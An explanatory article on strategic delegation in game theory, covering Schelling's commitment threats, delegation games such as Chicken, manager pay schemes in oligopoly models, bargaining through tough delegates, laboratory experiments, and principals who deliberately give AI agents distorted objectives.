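# Strategic delegation and the incentive to give AI agents distorted objectives

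## How can an agent that does not share your goals serve you better?

Strategic delegation means choosing an agent, or the objective it will pursue, to influence how other people act. The principal is the person, firm, electorate or state that the agent acts for, and the delegate is the agent itself, whether human or AI. Researchers have used the idea to explain why a firm's owners might pay its managers for sales rather than profit, why a client might want a lawyer more stubborn than she is, and why voters might elect someone more extreme than themselves. People now also act through AI agents, whose objectives somebody sets by instruction or training, and a principal who can set her agent's objective can give it one that differs from her own.

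People usually delegate a task because the agent does it better, knows more or has time to spare, the reasons Korinek and Balwit (2022) give in *Aligned with Whom*. For those purposes, the ideal is a faithful delegate, one that pursues exactly its principal's true preferences, and any gap between their goals hurts the principal. The claim behind strategic delegation is that the gap can help the principal when another party observes the delegate and chooses its own actions in response.

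### Schelling's thugs and commanders

Thomas Schelling came to this claim through threats in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). He defines a threat as an assertion that you will do something if the other side misbehaves, even though you would prefer not to do it when the time came. The other side can work out your preferences about as well as you can, so if punishing them would hurt you, they will expect you to back down. A threat therefore needs a commitment behind it, something that removes your choice.

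You can make a threat more credible by giving someone else the decision to carry it out. Schelling's examples include thugs who collect for an extortionist, sadists who guard prisoners, and a military commander with well-known motives to whom a government conspicuously hands authority. The person in charge might shrink from the punishment, or see no profit in it once the threat had failed, but the delegate would go ahead. Schelling therefore writes that "it may also be rational for a player to select irrational partners or agents". The agent need not be irrational, though, since a sadist can be rational and still prefer to carry out the punishment. A delegate may also follow through to protect its reputation. A motorist who settles a claim out of court cannot threaten a lawsuit as convincingly as her insurance company can, because the company has a reputation to keep up for the next accident.

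In an example from Schelling, two players, Row and Column, have two options each, and Column moves first. If Row plays for himself, Column can predict his best response to each option and choose the one that gives Column 5 and Row 1. Now suppose Row irrevocably hands his move to a third party whose own small stake in the outcome makes him prefer one of Row's options whatever Column does. Column can no longer get that outcome and does best by switching options, which gives Row 5. Even if Row has to fund the third party's stake, which comes to 2, he keeps 3. The third party has no special skill and no moves that Row lacked, so Row gains only because the third party has different preferences.

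Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, traces much of modern game theory back to Schelling's book. He notes that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, two of the theorists who built the field, credited Schelling with being the first to show how much depends on whether a player can commit.

### The delegation game

Later economists modeled the situation as a two-stage game called the delegation game. First, the principals choose their delegates, or the objectives their delegates will have. Then the delegates play, and each principal judges the result by her own true preferences.

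To solve such a game, one first works out how each possible pair of delegates would play, and then asks which delegate each principal would rather have sent. The predicted play is usually a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is a best response, meaning the one that serves it best given what the others do. A delegate's commitment value is whatever its principal gains because others adjust to a delegate that will not act as she would.

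*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) illustrates the two stages with a small example. One player makes an offer and the other accepts or refuses. A low offer gives the proposer $5 and the responder $1, a high offer gives them $1 and $5, and a refusal gives both nothing. A responder who plays for herself will accept $1 rather than nothing, so the proposer offers low. If she instead hires an agent whose contract pays him only for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one, a proposer who can see the contract offers high. The responder then gets $5 less the cost of the agent, so hiring him is worthwhile if he costs less than $4. An agent whose contract aligned his interests with hers would accept the low offer, as she would have, and leave her with $1 less his cost.

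### Agents that fail and agents that differ on purpose

People who worry about AI agents usually have a different mismatch in mind. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, call it a control problem, in which the agent does not act in line with its principal's preferences, as when a self-driving car takes the motorway although its passenger would rather go along the beach. According to Korinek and Balwit, this can happen because the principal has not worked out what she wants, because she conveys it badly, or because the agent fails to turn the goal it received into the right actions. Much AI alignment research aims to fix these problems, and researchers often call the goal intent alignment, meaning that the system tries to do what its principal wants.

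When a principal distorts an objective deliberately, none of those three steps has gone wrong. She knows what she wants and chooses to give the delegate a different objective, which the delegate pursues exactly. An observer who looks only at the delegate may not be able to distinguish this from a mistake. Sourbut and colleagues, for example, measure alignment by comparing the principal's utility function (a numerical score for each outcome) with the agent's, so an agent with a distorted objective would fall short of perfect alignment whether the distortion was deliberate or accidental. Their paper also uses the name "delegation games", but it leaves out the stage where principals respond to each other's choice of agents, so it does not address why a principal might want a poorly aligned agent.

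Whether the principal would accept a free fix for the mismatch is a better test of whether it is a failure or a deliberate strategy. She would accept if the agent were failing her, but if she had arranged the mismatch, she would refuse while her rival was still deciding what to do. If the rival then defied the agent's threat and the agent was about to carry it out, she would want the fix, but the strategy works only if she can't get it.

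Removing one of an agent's options can distort it without making it tougher or changing its values. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models people who choose between an AI agent that can only cooperate and one that can also cheat. They see each other's choice and then play a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which both do well by cooperating but each does better by cheating. The user's preferences stay the same. To the other player, an agent that cannot cheat is equivalent to one that would never want to.

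### A worked example: Chicken

Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The entries below give your payoff first and your rival's second.

| | Rival swerves | Rival goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **You swerve** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **You go straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A driver does best by going straight against a rival who swerves (4 rather than 3) and by swerving against a rival who goes straight (1 rather than 0). The game therefore has two equilibria in which one driver yields and the other goes straight, and a third in which each driver swerves half the time. In the third, swerving gives 3 or 1 with equal chances and going straight gives 4 or 0, so both average 2 and neither driver has a reason to change. The drivers crash one time in four. We assume the third equilibrium is what happens when two principals each send a faithful delegate and no custom decides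 who gives way.

Now suppose you replace your faithful delegate with one that acts as if a crash were worth 2 instead of 0. Going straight is then better for it whether the rival swerves (4 against 3) or not (2 against 1), so it always goes straight. Your rival's faithful delegate, facing a car that will not turn, swerves because 1 is better than 0, and you get 4. The crash never happens, so your delegate's misjudgement of it does not lower your payoff.

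Your rival can do the same, of course. If both of you send such delegates, both cars go straight and you each get 0. Economists would call this Pareto-worse than sending two faithful delegates: at least one party loses by it and nobody gains. Here both lose. Seen from the first stage, where principals pick delegates, the payoffs are these:

| | Rival sends faithful | Rival sends distorted |
|---|---|---|
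| **You send faithful** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **You send distorted** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

A principal's best response to a faithful delegate is a distorted one, which earns her 4 instead of 2, but if the other delegate is distorted she does better with a faithful one, which earns 1 instead of 0. The choice of delegate is therefore itself a game of Chicken. If the principals randomise at this stage too, in equilibrium each sends a distorted delegate two times in three and averages 4/3, less than the 2 each would get if neither could distort a delegate. The chance of a crash rises from one in four to nearly one in two. A principal who can choose a distorted delegate first, and be seen to do so, still gets 4.

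The gain from a distorted delegate depends on what would have happened with a faithful one. Myerson analyses a game with the same structure, in which two people each choose to claim an asset or defer. He interprets the equilibria in which one claims and the other defers as ownership, since everybody expects that outcome. If custom already gives you the road, you get 4 with a faithful delegate, and a distorted one adds nothing.

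The distortion also has to be big enough. The delegate will go straight whatever the rival does only if it values a crash at more than 1. If it values a crash at 0.5, the three equilibria survive, but in the randomised one your rival now goes straight two times in three, and your average payoff falls from 2 to 1.5. The 1.5 isn't a forecast for real drivers, because in a randomised equilibrium each side's odds are whatever keeps the other side indifferent. Schelling makes a similar point about penalties that people attach to their own retreat. A penalty that is too small convinces nobody, so the player has only imposed a loss on himself.

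### What the gain depends on

The delegate served you better in that example because the rival knew or could infer the delegate's objective, you could not easily change it afterwards, and the rival responded to it.

The advantage disappears if your rival believes that your delegate is an ordinary one. His delegate still swerves half the time while yours always goes straight, so you average 2, the same as with a faithful delegate, but with twice as many crashes. This is why Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, assume that everyone knows the contracts between principals and their agents, though Koçkesen and Ok argue that seeing a rival hire an agent at all can sometimes be enough. For AI agents, Ao and Wu point to the Agent2Agent protocol, a technical standard that requires an agent to provide a card listing its identity, provider, version and capabilities. The card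 does not yet certify what the agent will refuse to do. In Ao and Wu's model, the commitment is weaker when people see each other's choice of AI only some of the time.

The objective also has to be hard to change. If you could grab the wheel at the last second you would, since 1 is better than 0, and a rival who knows this has no reason to swerve. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, gives the example of a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, and shows the seller the bet. The seller can then offer the third party a modest sum to cancel it. A bargaining agent strengthens the buyer's position when the agent's instructions are hard or impossible to change and the other side can see that they are, for instance because the board that issued them cannot meet again for months.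 By default, an AI agent's user can rewrite its prompt in seconds, so the prompt commits her to very little unless a contract, a platform's rules or lack of time keeps her from editing it.

The other side must also be able and willing to adjust. All of your gain in Chicken comes from the rival's swerve. In Ao and Wu's model, some people cooperate if they expect cooperation, and an agent that can only cooperate wins them over. Selfish players cheat whatever they face, so against them the same agent only leaves its user open to being cheated. A rival who would have adjusted may also have already committed himself. Schelling imagines a buyer and a seller who bargain by post, where a signed offer binds the sender at once but the other party learns of it only on delivery. If each signs before the other's letter arrives, both are bound to prices that do not meet, and there is no sale.

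## Why would owners pay managers for sales instead of profit?

A firm's owners usually want profit, yet they often tie their managers' pay to other measures, such as sales or output. John Vickers published a model of how this could serve the owners in 1985, and Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Sklivas (1987) followed with closely related ones. An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each one's best choice depends on what the others do. In these delegation games, the owners are principals who care only about profit, and the managers are their delegates.

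### The model

Two firms make the same product. Firm 1 produces q1 units and firm 2 produces q2, and the price is a − q1 − q2, so it falls as they produce more. Each unit costs c to make. A firm's sales are price × output, and its profit is (price − c) × output.

In the first stage, each owner chooses a weight w and pays her manager on w × profit + (1 − w) × sales. Cost appears in profit but not in sales, so the manager's objective simplifies to

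(price − w × c) × output.

A manager with w = 1 maximises the owner's true profit. One with w = 0.8 acts like a profit-maximiser whose costs are a fifth lower than they are. The manager's perceived cost, k, is w × c. The distortion need not make him more expensive to employ, because the owner can adjust the fixed part of his salary until he earns what he could earn elsewhere.

In the second stage the managers, who know each other's pay schemes, choose their outputs at the same time. Manager 1 expands until the revenue from one more unit equals his perceived cost, which happens at

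q1 = (a − q2 − k1) / 2.

This is his best response to q2. For every extra unit he expects from his rival, he produces half a unit less. Solving the two managers' best responses together gives

q1 = (a − 2k1 + k2) / 3 and price = (a + k1 + k2) / 3.

If owner 1 lowers her manager's perceived cost, firm 1 produces more and firm 2 cuts its output by half as much. Owner 1 knows this when she sets the pay scheme. She chooses k1 to maximise her true profit, (price − c) × q1, and the answer is

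k1 = (6c − a − k2) / 4.

### A worked example

Let a = 1 and c = 1/2. The table compares the case where both managers are faithful, the case where one is distorted and the other faithful, and the equilibrium, where both owners distort their managers' objectives. Consumer surplus is what buyers would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay.

| | Both faithful | Owner 1 distorts alone | Both distort |
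|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived costs | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/8, 1/2 | 2/5, 2/5 |
| Outputs | 1/6, 1/6 | 1/4, 1/8 | 1/5, 1/5 |
| Price | 2/3 | 5/8 | 3/5 |
| Profits | 1/36, 1/36 | 1/32, 1/64 | 1/50, 1/50 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.056 | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| Profits plus consumer surplus | 0.111 | 0.117 | 0.120 |

If only firm 1's owner distorts her manager's objective, she puts a weight of 0.75 on profit and 0.25 on sales. Her profit rises from 1/36 to 1/32, and firm 2's falls to 1/64. The whole gain comes from firm 2 cutting its output from 1/6 to 1/8, which holds the price up. If firm 2 kept producing 1/6, firm 1 would earn only 1/48 by producing 1/4, less than it earned before.

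Owner 1 gets the Stackelberg outcome, the result when one player commits first and the other responds. Her manager perceives a cost of 3/8, so he wants to produce 1/4 when firm 2 produces 1/8. Telling a faithful manager to announce an output of 1/4 would not get her this outcome, because firm 1's most profitable response to 1/8 is 3/16. He would cut back, and firm 2's manager would expect him to.

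Owner 2 has the same opportunity. When both owners take it, each puts a weight of 0.8 on profit and earns 1/50, which is 28% less than with faithful managers. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) reaches the same figures for firms that report false costs to learning algorithms.

The owners' problem differs from the one the drivers faced in Chicken. Suppose each owner can only choose between a faithful manager and one with a perceived cost of 2/5. Owner 1's profit, in units of 1/900, is then:

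| | Rival's manager is faithful | Rival's manager is distorted |
|---|---|---|
| **Owner 1's manager is faithful** | 25 | 16 |
| **Owner 1's manager is distorted** | 28 | 18 |

In Chicken, a principal who faced a distorted delegate did better with a faithful one. Here an owner earns more with a distorted manager whether her rival's manager is faithful or distorted, so a faithful manager is a dominated choice and the owners are in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If owners can choose the weights freely, an owner wants a smaller distortion when her rival's manager is tougher, but she still wants some as long as she can make a profit.

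### Who loses

The owners lose, but the firms' customers gain more than the owners lose. Total output rises from 1/3 to 2/5, the price falls by a tenth, and the sum of profits and consumer surplus rises by 8%. A regulator who cared about that sum would have no reason to stop owners from paying managers for sales. The outcome is Pareto-worse than the one with faithful managers only if we count the two owners and not the buyers.

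Distortion does not always hurt both owners. Fershtman and Judd show that when the firms' costs differ, distorted managers shift production towards the lower-cost firm, which also improves efficiency. Suppose firm 1's unit cost is 0.3 and firm 2's stays at 0.5. Firm 1's share of the market rises from 75% with faithful managers to 92% with distorted ones, and its profit rises from 0.090 to 0.097. Firm 2's profit falls from 0.010 to less than 0.001. An owner with a large enough cost advantage is therefore better off when both owners distort their managers' incentives.

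When a is more than six times c, the equilibrium weight on profit is negative, so owners penalise their managers for profit and reward them for sales. With a = 1 and c = 0.1, the weight on profit is −0.8 and the weight on sales is 1.8.

### When the incentive weakens

A monopolist has no rival to influence, so she wants a manager who maximises profit. Fershtman and Judd prove that the distortion also disappears as the number of firms grows without limit, because each firm then has little influence on the others. In the example above, the equilibrium weight on profit is 0.8 with two or three firms and 0.91 with ten. The model therefore predicts the most distorted pay in markets with a few competitors.

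Uncertainty about costs has a similar effect. An owner has to decide how much weight to put on sales before she knows what production will cost, and a weight that suits one level of cost will be wrong for another. Fershtman and Judd find that owners stay closer to paying for profit when the two firms' costs vary independently. The distortion is larger when a common cause, such as the price of a raw material they both use, moves both firms' costs.

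A more awkward problem is that the result depends on which contracts owners can write. Suppose an owner could order her manager to produce exactly 1/6, whatever happens. Her rival would then gain nothing from a tougher manager, because her firm's output wouldn't respond, and would do best by producing 1/6 as well. The faithful outcome is therefore also an equilibrium, and both owners prefer it to the one with sales incentives. Fershtman and Judd concede that their result is unconvincing if owners know the state of the market in advance, but they reply that owners usually don't, and that they hire managers partly to react to conditions as they arise. A manager with a fixed quota couldn't react. A manager paid for profit could, but a rival owner can exploit that flexibility.

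### When firms compete on price

So far each firm has chosen how much to produce. Suppose instead that the firms sell similar but not identical goods and each sets its own price. Let each firm's sales be 1 − its own price + half its rival's price, and let each unit again cost 1/2. With faithful managers, both firms charge 1, sell 1/2 and earn 0.250.

A tougher manager would now hurt his owner, because if he cut his price, the rival's manager would cut his too. An owner prefers a softer manager, since his higher price encourages the rival to charge more. She gets one by setting w above 1, which rewards him for profit and penalizes him for sales. In equilibrium both owners set w at about 1.14, so the managers act as if a unit cost 0.57. They charge about 1.05, and each firm earns 0.260.

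Both owners gain this time, although their prices remain far from the 1.25 that would maximise their joint profit. Their customers pay more and buy less. Sklivas concludes that, relative to the textbook benchmark for each market, delegation moves firms that compete in quantities towards perfect competition and firms that compete in prices towards collusion. An owner who softens her manager helps her rival more than herself. If only owner 1 does so, she earns 0.251 and the rival earns 0.259.

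Economists call choices strategic substitutes if a rival backs off when you push harder, and strategic complements if the rival pushes harder too. Quantities in the first model are substitutes, and prices in the second are complements. A principal who wants a rival to hold back should send a tougher delegate if the choices are substitutes and a softer one if they are complements. Chicken follows the rule for substitutes, since a driver who will certainly go straight makes the other want to swerve.

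Fershtman and Judd make the broader claim that an owner will distort her manager's incentives in whatever direction makes opposing managers change their behaviour to her advantage. If advertising would lead competitors to advertise less, she rewards her manager for advertising or hires someone known to like it. Competing owners may distort incentives in opposite directions. If one firm sets a price while its rival, for technical reasons, has to fix a quantity, the first owner may want a manager who overproduces, while the second may want a manager who holds back.

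Aggarwal and Samwick (1996) argue in *Executive Compensation, Strategic Competition, and Relative Performance Evaluation* that the need to soften competition explains why executives' pay depends less on shareholder value than economists would otherwise expect.

### Paying managers to beat their rivals

The contrast between quantity and price competition partly reflects the type of contract. In Miller and Pazgal's (2001) *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, each owner pays a manager based on their firm's profit plus a positive or negative multiple of the rival's profit. A negative multiple rewards the manager for reducing the rival's profit, while a positive one gives the manager a reason to compete less aggressively.

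Take the demand from the last example, but with no production costs. With faithful managers, firms that set quantities end up with higher prices than firms that set prices. Once owners can use relative pay, the difference vanishes:

| | Firms set prices | Firms set quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Price with faithful managers | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Each firm's profit with faithful managers | 0.444 | 0.480 |
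| Equilibrium weight on the rival's profit | +1/3 | −1/5 |
| Price with relative pay | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Each firm's profit with relative pay | 0.469 | 0.469 |

When a manager's pay depends partly on the rival's profit, owners still make price-setting managers less aggressive and quantity-setting managers more aggressive, but the outcome is the same under both kinds of competition. Miller and Pazgal attribute this to how much control the contract gives the owner. A weight on sales changes how much a manager produces regardless of what the rival does, but not how strongly he reacts to the rival. A weight on the rival's profit does change the strength of that reaction, which in their model gives owners enough control to reach the same outcome either way.

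More control can also leave the theory with no definite prediction. Miller and Pazgal show that if an owner can independently set both how much her manager produces and how strongly he reacts, any combination of positive prices and quantities consistent with demand can be an equilibrium. Predicting the outcome of delegation therefore requires knowing which objectives principals can give. The law may rule some out. Fershtman and Judd left the rival's profit out of their contracts partly because paying a manager to increase a competitor's profit might be illegal as an aid to collusion.

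### A laboratory test

In *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) tested the quantity model with 72 students in Berlin. Each market had two firms, each with one student as owner and another as manager. At the start of each of 15 "years", the owners chose between a contract that paid the manager for profit and one that added a bonus for sales. Everyone in the market saw both choices, and then the managers chose their outputs from 16, 20, 24 and 28. In theory, both owners should offer the bonus and both managers should produce 24. If neither owner offered it, the managers should produce 20 each.

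The researchers ran three versions. In the first, the same two firms faced each other throughout, and managers chose outputs four times a year. In the second, each firm met a new rival every year, but managers still chose four times. In the third, firms met a new rival every year and managers chose once a year. The researchers added the third version after the theory had failed in the first two, to give it its best chance.

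In the three versions of the experiment, owners chose the bonus in only 32, 29 and 48 of the 180 decisions in each, or about one in five overall. In the first two versions they chose it less often over time, and in the second no owner chose it in the last five years.

The managers' behaviour explains much of this. When only one manager had a bonus, he should have produced 28 and the other should have backed off to 16. Instead, the manager without a bonus produced between 20.6 and 23.0 on average, and the one with the bonus between 23.9 and 26.3. The working-paper version, Huck, Müller and Normann (2000), in *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets*, gives the resulting payoffs. These are the owner's points when the same two firms met throughout:

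| | Rival pays for profit | Rival offers a bonus |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicted: pay for profit** | 400 | 260 |
| **Predicted: offer a bonus** | 450 | 290 |
| **Actual: pay for profit** | 416 | 272 |
| **Actual: offer a bonus** | 293 | 253 |

The owners no longer faced a Prisoner's Dilemma. An owner who offered a bonus while her rival did not should have gained 50 points, but on average she earned 123 fewer than if neither had offered one. Paying for profit was the better choice in all three versions. When managers met just once, though, its advantage against a rival who also paid for profit was only 15 points. The comparison against a rival who offered a bonus is less reliable, because both owners offered one in only 13 of the 270 market-years.

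Huck and colleagues think that managers without a bonus were punishing aggressive rivals, even though this lowered their own earnings. Against an output of 24, for example, such a manager earned 42 points by producing 20 and only 37 by matching his rival. They suggest that people dislike ending up with less than the other side and will give up earnings to avoid it. Cooperation between owners may also have played a part. But cooperation usually fades over time in other Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, whereas these owners increasingly avoided the bonus or at least showed no significant move towards it. Managers colluded a little when both had profit contracts and met repeatedly, but not enough to explain the owners' choices.

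The experiment casts doubt on the assumption that a rival will give way when that is his best response. The two firms were identical, so a manager who gave way fell behind someone in exactly his position, which may have made the theory less likely to hold. Huck and colleagues suggest that firms with different costs might behave more as predicted, since some inequality would then be unavoidable.

Later laboratory evidence is more favourable. *Delegation with complements and substitutes* (Potters and Yang, 2019) reports that in an experiment published by Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues in 2016, principals made their agents more aggressive by paying them less when competitors' profits were higher. Miller and Pazgal derive the same negative weight on competitors' profits for firms that set quantities. However, *Executive compensation in oligopolies* (2000) tested the sales model's predictions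 on the actual pay of executives and failed to confirm them.

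## Does sending a tougher negotiator pay?

When both owners in the quantity model distort their managers' objectives, each firm earns less, but both keep selling and their customers pay lower prices. In a negotiation over a fixed sum, by contrast, any extra share a tougher delegate wins for its principal comes out of the other side's share, and if both delegates are too tough, they reach no deal and neither principal gets anything.

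### Splitting 100

Two sides can divide 100 if their delegates agree on how, and they get nothing otherwise. Each delegate acts as if walking away were worth some amount d to it, so it refuses any deal that gives its side less than d. Walking away is really worth 0 to both principals, so a faithful delegate has a d of 0. The delegates know each other's d. They set aside d1 for side 1 and d2 for side 2, and share whatever remains equally. Side 1 therefore gets

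d1 + (100 − d1 − d2) / 2 = (100 + d1 − d2) / 2.

John Nash proposed in 1950 that bargainers would settle on the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal, now called the Nash bargaining solution. If each extra unit of money is worth the same to a bargainer however much he already has, the two sides split the surplus equally.

| d1 | d2 | Side 1 gets | Side 2 gets |
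|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

If only side 1 distorts its delegate's objective, it gains 20. If side 2 does the same, each side gets 50, as it would have without the distortions. If each delegate instead insists on at least 60, they need 120 in total, so there is no deal, which is worse for both principals than almost any division of the 100.

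Neither principal wants to stop at 40, because each point she adds to her delegate's d brings her another half point as long as d1 and d2 add up to no more than 100. When they add up to exactly 100, nothing remains to share and each side gets its d. Any such pair, whether 50 and 50 or 90 and 10, is a Nash equilibrium, since a principal who lowers her d gets less and one who raises it loses the deal. Setting both at 100 is also an equilibrium, but there is no deal and both principals get nothing. Neither can gain by lowering her d alone, because the other delegate won't accept less than the whole sum.

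Principals who choose their delegates at the same time have to guess what the other will do. Suppose each can choose only a d of 40 or 60:

| | Rival chooses 40 | Rival chooses 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **You choose 40** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **You choose 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken again. You do better by choosing 60 if you think there is less than a one in five chance that your rival will choose it too. In the randomised equilibrium, each side chooses 60 one time in five, the talks fail one time in 25, and each side gets 48 on average.

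A principal who knows less about her rival may be willing to accept a higher risk that the talks fail. Suppose she thinks the rival's d is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A faithful delegate would always get a deal but would average only 25. Her best choice is to give her delegate a d of about 33, which gets her 33 on average even though the talks fail one time in three.

### Paying a delegate to fail

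A principal can use a contract to give a human delegate a high d. *Strategic delegation in Nash bargaining* (Kirstein, 2024) studies contracts that pay a delegate a percentage of what he wins, or a bonus if he fails to reach a deal. In the splitting example, a delegate who earns 5% of what he wins and a bonus of 2 for failure will refuse anything below 40, because 5% of 40 is 2. Against a faithful delegate he wins 70, and his principal keeps 66.5 after paying him.

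Only the ratio of the bonus to the percentage determines how tough the delegate is, so the principal can get the same d for less by lowering both. If the delegate earns 1% and a bonus of 0.4, he still holds out for at least 40 and still wins 70, but his principal keeps 69.3. Kirstein finds that the best contract combines a small percentage with a high reward for failure, and that it does not depend on the delegate's bargaining skill. In an earlier version, *Optimal Delegation in Nash Bargaining* (2008), he contrasts this with the conventional advice to give an agent a large share of the result and a small or even negative bonus for failure.

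The conventional advice makes sense if the goal is to get an agent to work hard. Kirstein's contract is designed to make the other side concede, on the assumption that the other side will do so.

### Which delegate to send, and with how much authority

A delegate's attitude to risk, as well as his pay, can make him tough. In Nash's solution, a bargainer who dislikes risk gets less, because he will give up more to avoid ending with nothing. *Essays on Bargaining and Delegation* (Segendorff, 1998) reviews several papers that build on this. Crawford and Varian showed in 1979 that if bargainers can misreport their preferences, each does best to claim not to mind risk, whatever the other claims. Burtraw allowed a wider range of false reports in 1992 and found many equilibria, as in the splitting example.

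In a second model, from Burtraw's *Bargaining with Noisy Delegation* (1993), principals communicate their instructions imperfectly. The agents sometimes fail to agree, and the dispute then goes to a fallback such as arbitration. As the noise shrinks towards zero, the principals' choices settle on one of the many equilibria from the earlier model. A little noise therefore makes the outcome easier to predict, though some negotiations fail.

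Uncertainty does not cause bargaining to fail in every model. Lamprecht and Thum let an offer-maker and a responder delegate to agents whose decision rules the other side cannot see. The responder benefits from this opacity, and the two sides always reach an agreement. However, they are bargaining over a public good, which benefits both sides whoever pays for it, and they agree to provide too little of it.

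Jones (1989), in *Have your lawyer call my lawyer*, studies bargaining in which both sides choose their negotiators strategically. According to Segendorff's summary, the principals in that model bargain over how to divide two goods, and one of them may do better than by bargaining in person, but only at the other's expense.

Segendorff's own model shows how much depends on what a delegate may do if talks fail. Two nations each divide their resources between a private good, such as health care, and a public good, such as cutting carbon emissions. A principal's payoff is

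x1 + x2 + 0.2 × ln(1 − x),

where x1 and x2 are the fractions that the two nations spend on the public good and x is her own nation's fraction. Left to herself, she would spend 80%. That is too little for the two principals together, because neither counts the benefit to the other, so both can gain from a deal in which each spends more.

Each principal picks an agent from her own population, where people differ in how much they care about the private good. The principal's own taste for it is 0.2, the number in the formula. Segendorff compares agents who have little authority with agents who have full authority. If the talks fail, the principal decides what to spend in the first case, and the agent decides in the second.

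| | Agent's taste for the private good | Spending on the public good | Each principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No negotiation | – | 80% | 1.278 |
| Principals negotiate in person | 0.20 | 90% | 1.340 |
| Agents with little authority | 0.28 | 86% | 1.327 |
| Agents with full authority | 0.50 | 75% | 1.223 |

Strategic delegation does limited damage when agents have little authority. A principal can always represent herself and be sure of a deal she prefers to no deal, so she never does worse than she would without negotiations. Each principal still prefers an agent slightly different from herself, and in this example both end up a little worse off than if they had negotiated in person.

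An agent with full authority also decides what its nation spends if the talks fail, so its preferences act as a threat. An agent with a taste of 0.5 would then spend only 50% on the public good, and the other nation's agent will concede a lot to avoid that. Each principal sends such an agent whatever the other does, and the two agents agree to spend 75%. Both nations would have been better off without negotiating.

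In another paper in the same thesis, Segendorff lets principals choose both whom to send and how much authority to give them. The principals choose agents who care relatively little about the public good and give them full authority. The safer arrangement, in which agents have little authority, would therefore require a rule that binds both sides.

### If the principal can change her mind

If a delegate holds out for 40 and is offered 30, its principal would like to soften the delegate's instructions, just as the driver in Chicken would like to grab the wheel.

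Bester and Sákovics, in *Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation*, model a seller who can bargain with a buyer herself or hire an intermediary. The intermediary can break off talks with the buyer to renegotiate his contract with the seller. Renegotiation takes time, and this delay is enough to preserve some of the advantage of having a delegate. They find that the seller always gains from delegating if the players are patient enough, even though patient players lose less from a delay. The gain is smaller in markets where search is more efficient.

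### Experiments with people

Most of the experiments use the ultimatum game, a version of Koçkesen and Ok's example in which the proposer can offer any split of a sum of money. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) summarises evidence that proposers offer 40–50% on average and that responders are very likely to reject offers of 20% or less. Responders therefore already act as if rejecting a low offer were worth something to them, even without a special contract, so a hired delegate who cares only about his fee might be softer than the person he represents.

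Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) found in *Strategic Delegation* that responders ended up with a smaller share when they used a delegate whose incentives the proposer could not see, because proposers expected the delegate to accept a tougher offer. Chlaß and Miettinen report that when the other side could see the delegate's incentives, delegation helped whichever side used it.

The proposers' gain is harder to explain through commitment. A proposer in an ultimatum game moves first and cannot take the offer back, so he can commit to a tough offer without a delegate. Yet Fershtman and Gneezy found that proposers got a larger share with a delegate, whether they had to use one or chose to. Perhaps responders are less inclined to punish a proposer when someone else made the offer. Some proposers seem to expect such leniency. In *Lying about Delegation* (2015), the responder could not check who had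 made the offer, and a significant number of proposers made it themselves but claimed that a third party had.

Other experiments found that delegation led to more generous offers. In *Delegated bargaining in a competitive agent market* (Choy, Hamman and colleagues, 2015), proposers hired agents who competed for the job. Responders received significantly higher offers when proposers had to use an agent than when proposers made the offers themselves. Choy and colleagues think their results differ from earlier ones because of differences in the agents' contracts and in the responder's power to refuse.

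Human agents also soften their instructions. Haruvy and Roth (2022), in *On the Impact of an Intermediary Agent in the Ultimatum Game*, asked proposers to suggest an offer between 0 and 10, and asked agents what they would offer in response to each possible suggestion. Forty people took part in each version of the experiment. In one version where agents could ignore the suggestion, an agent whose proposer suggested 0 was estimated to offer about 2.7, and one whose proposer suggested 5 was estimated to offer about 4.9. When proposers set a binding maximum or minimum instead, agents treated it much like a suggestion, except that they could not go beyond it. Someone who gives a human negotiator an extreme instruction can therefore expect a more moderate offer, while an AI negotiator that followed the instruction exactly would not soften it.

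Delegation can also waste money that bargainers could have shared. People who bargain face to face in the laboratory nearly always realise the available gains, but real negotiations often break down. *Bargaining through agents* (Schotter, Zheng and Snyder, 2000) proposed that this is because real negotiations usually take place between agents, and found a substantial increase in inefficiency when agents bargained in place of their principals. This is the most direct evidence that delegation causes failures, but it does not show that principals were deliberately choosing tough agents, since agents can also bargain badly for non-strategic reasons.

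Chlaß and Miettinen tested commitment without agents. A proposer and a responder divided 12 euros, and if they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 and the responder nothing. In one version, the responder could first announce a minimum share that she could not later lower. If both players cared only about money, the responder should demand 10 and the proposer should accept the remaining 2. Responders instead demanded about half or a little more. Their demands were less aggressive than proposers' offers in the ordinary ultimatum game, even though the incentives were the same.

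In another version, both players could commit at the same time, as in the splitting example when both principals choose d. Any pair of demands that adds up to 12 is an equilibrium, provided the proposer demands at least 2. The proposer gains nothing by committing, because she can wait for the responder's demand and offer exactly that. Committing only adds the risk that the two demands will be incompatible. Proposers committed anyway, mostly to an equal split, and responders stayed even closer to an equal split than when only they could commit.

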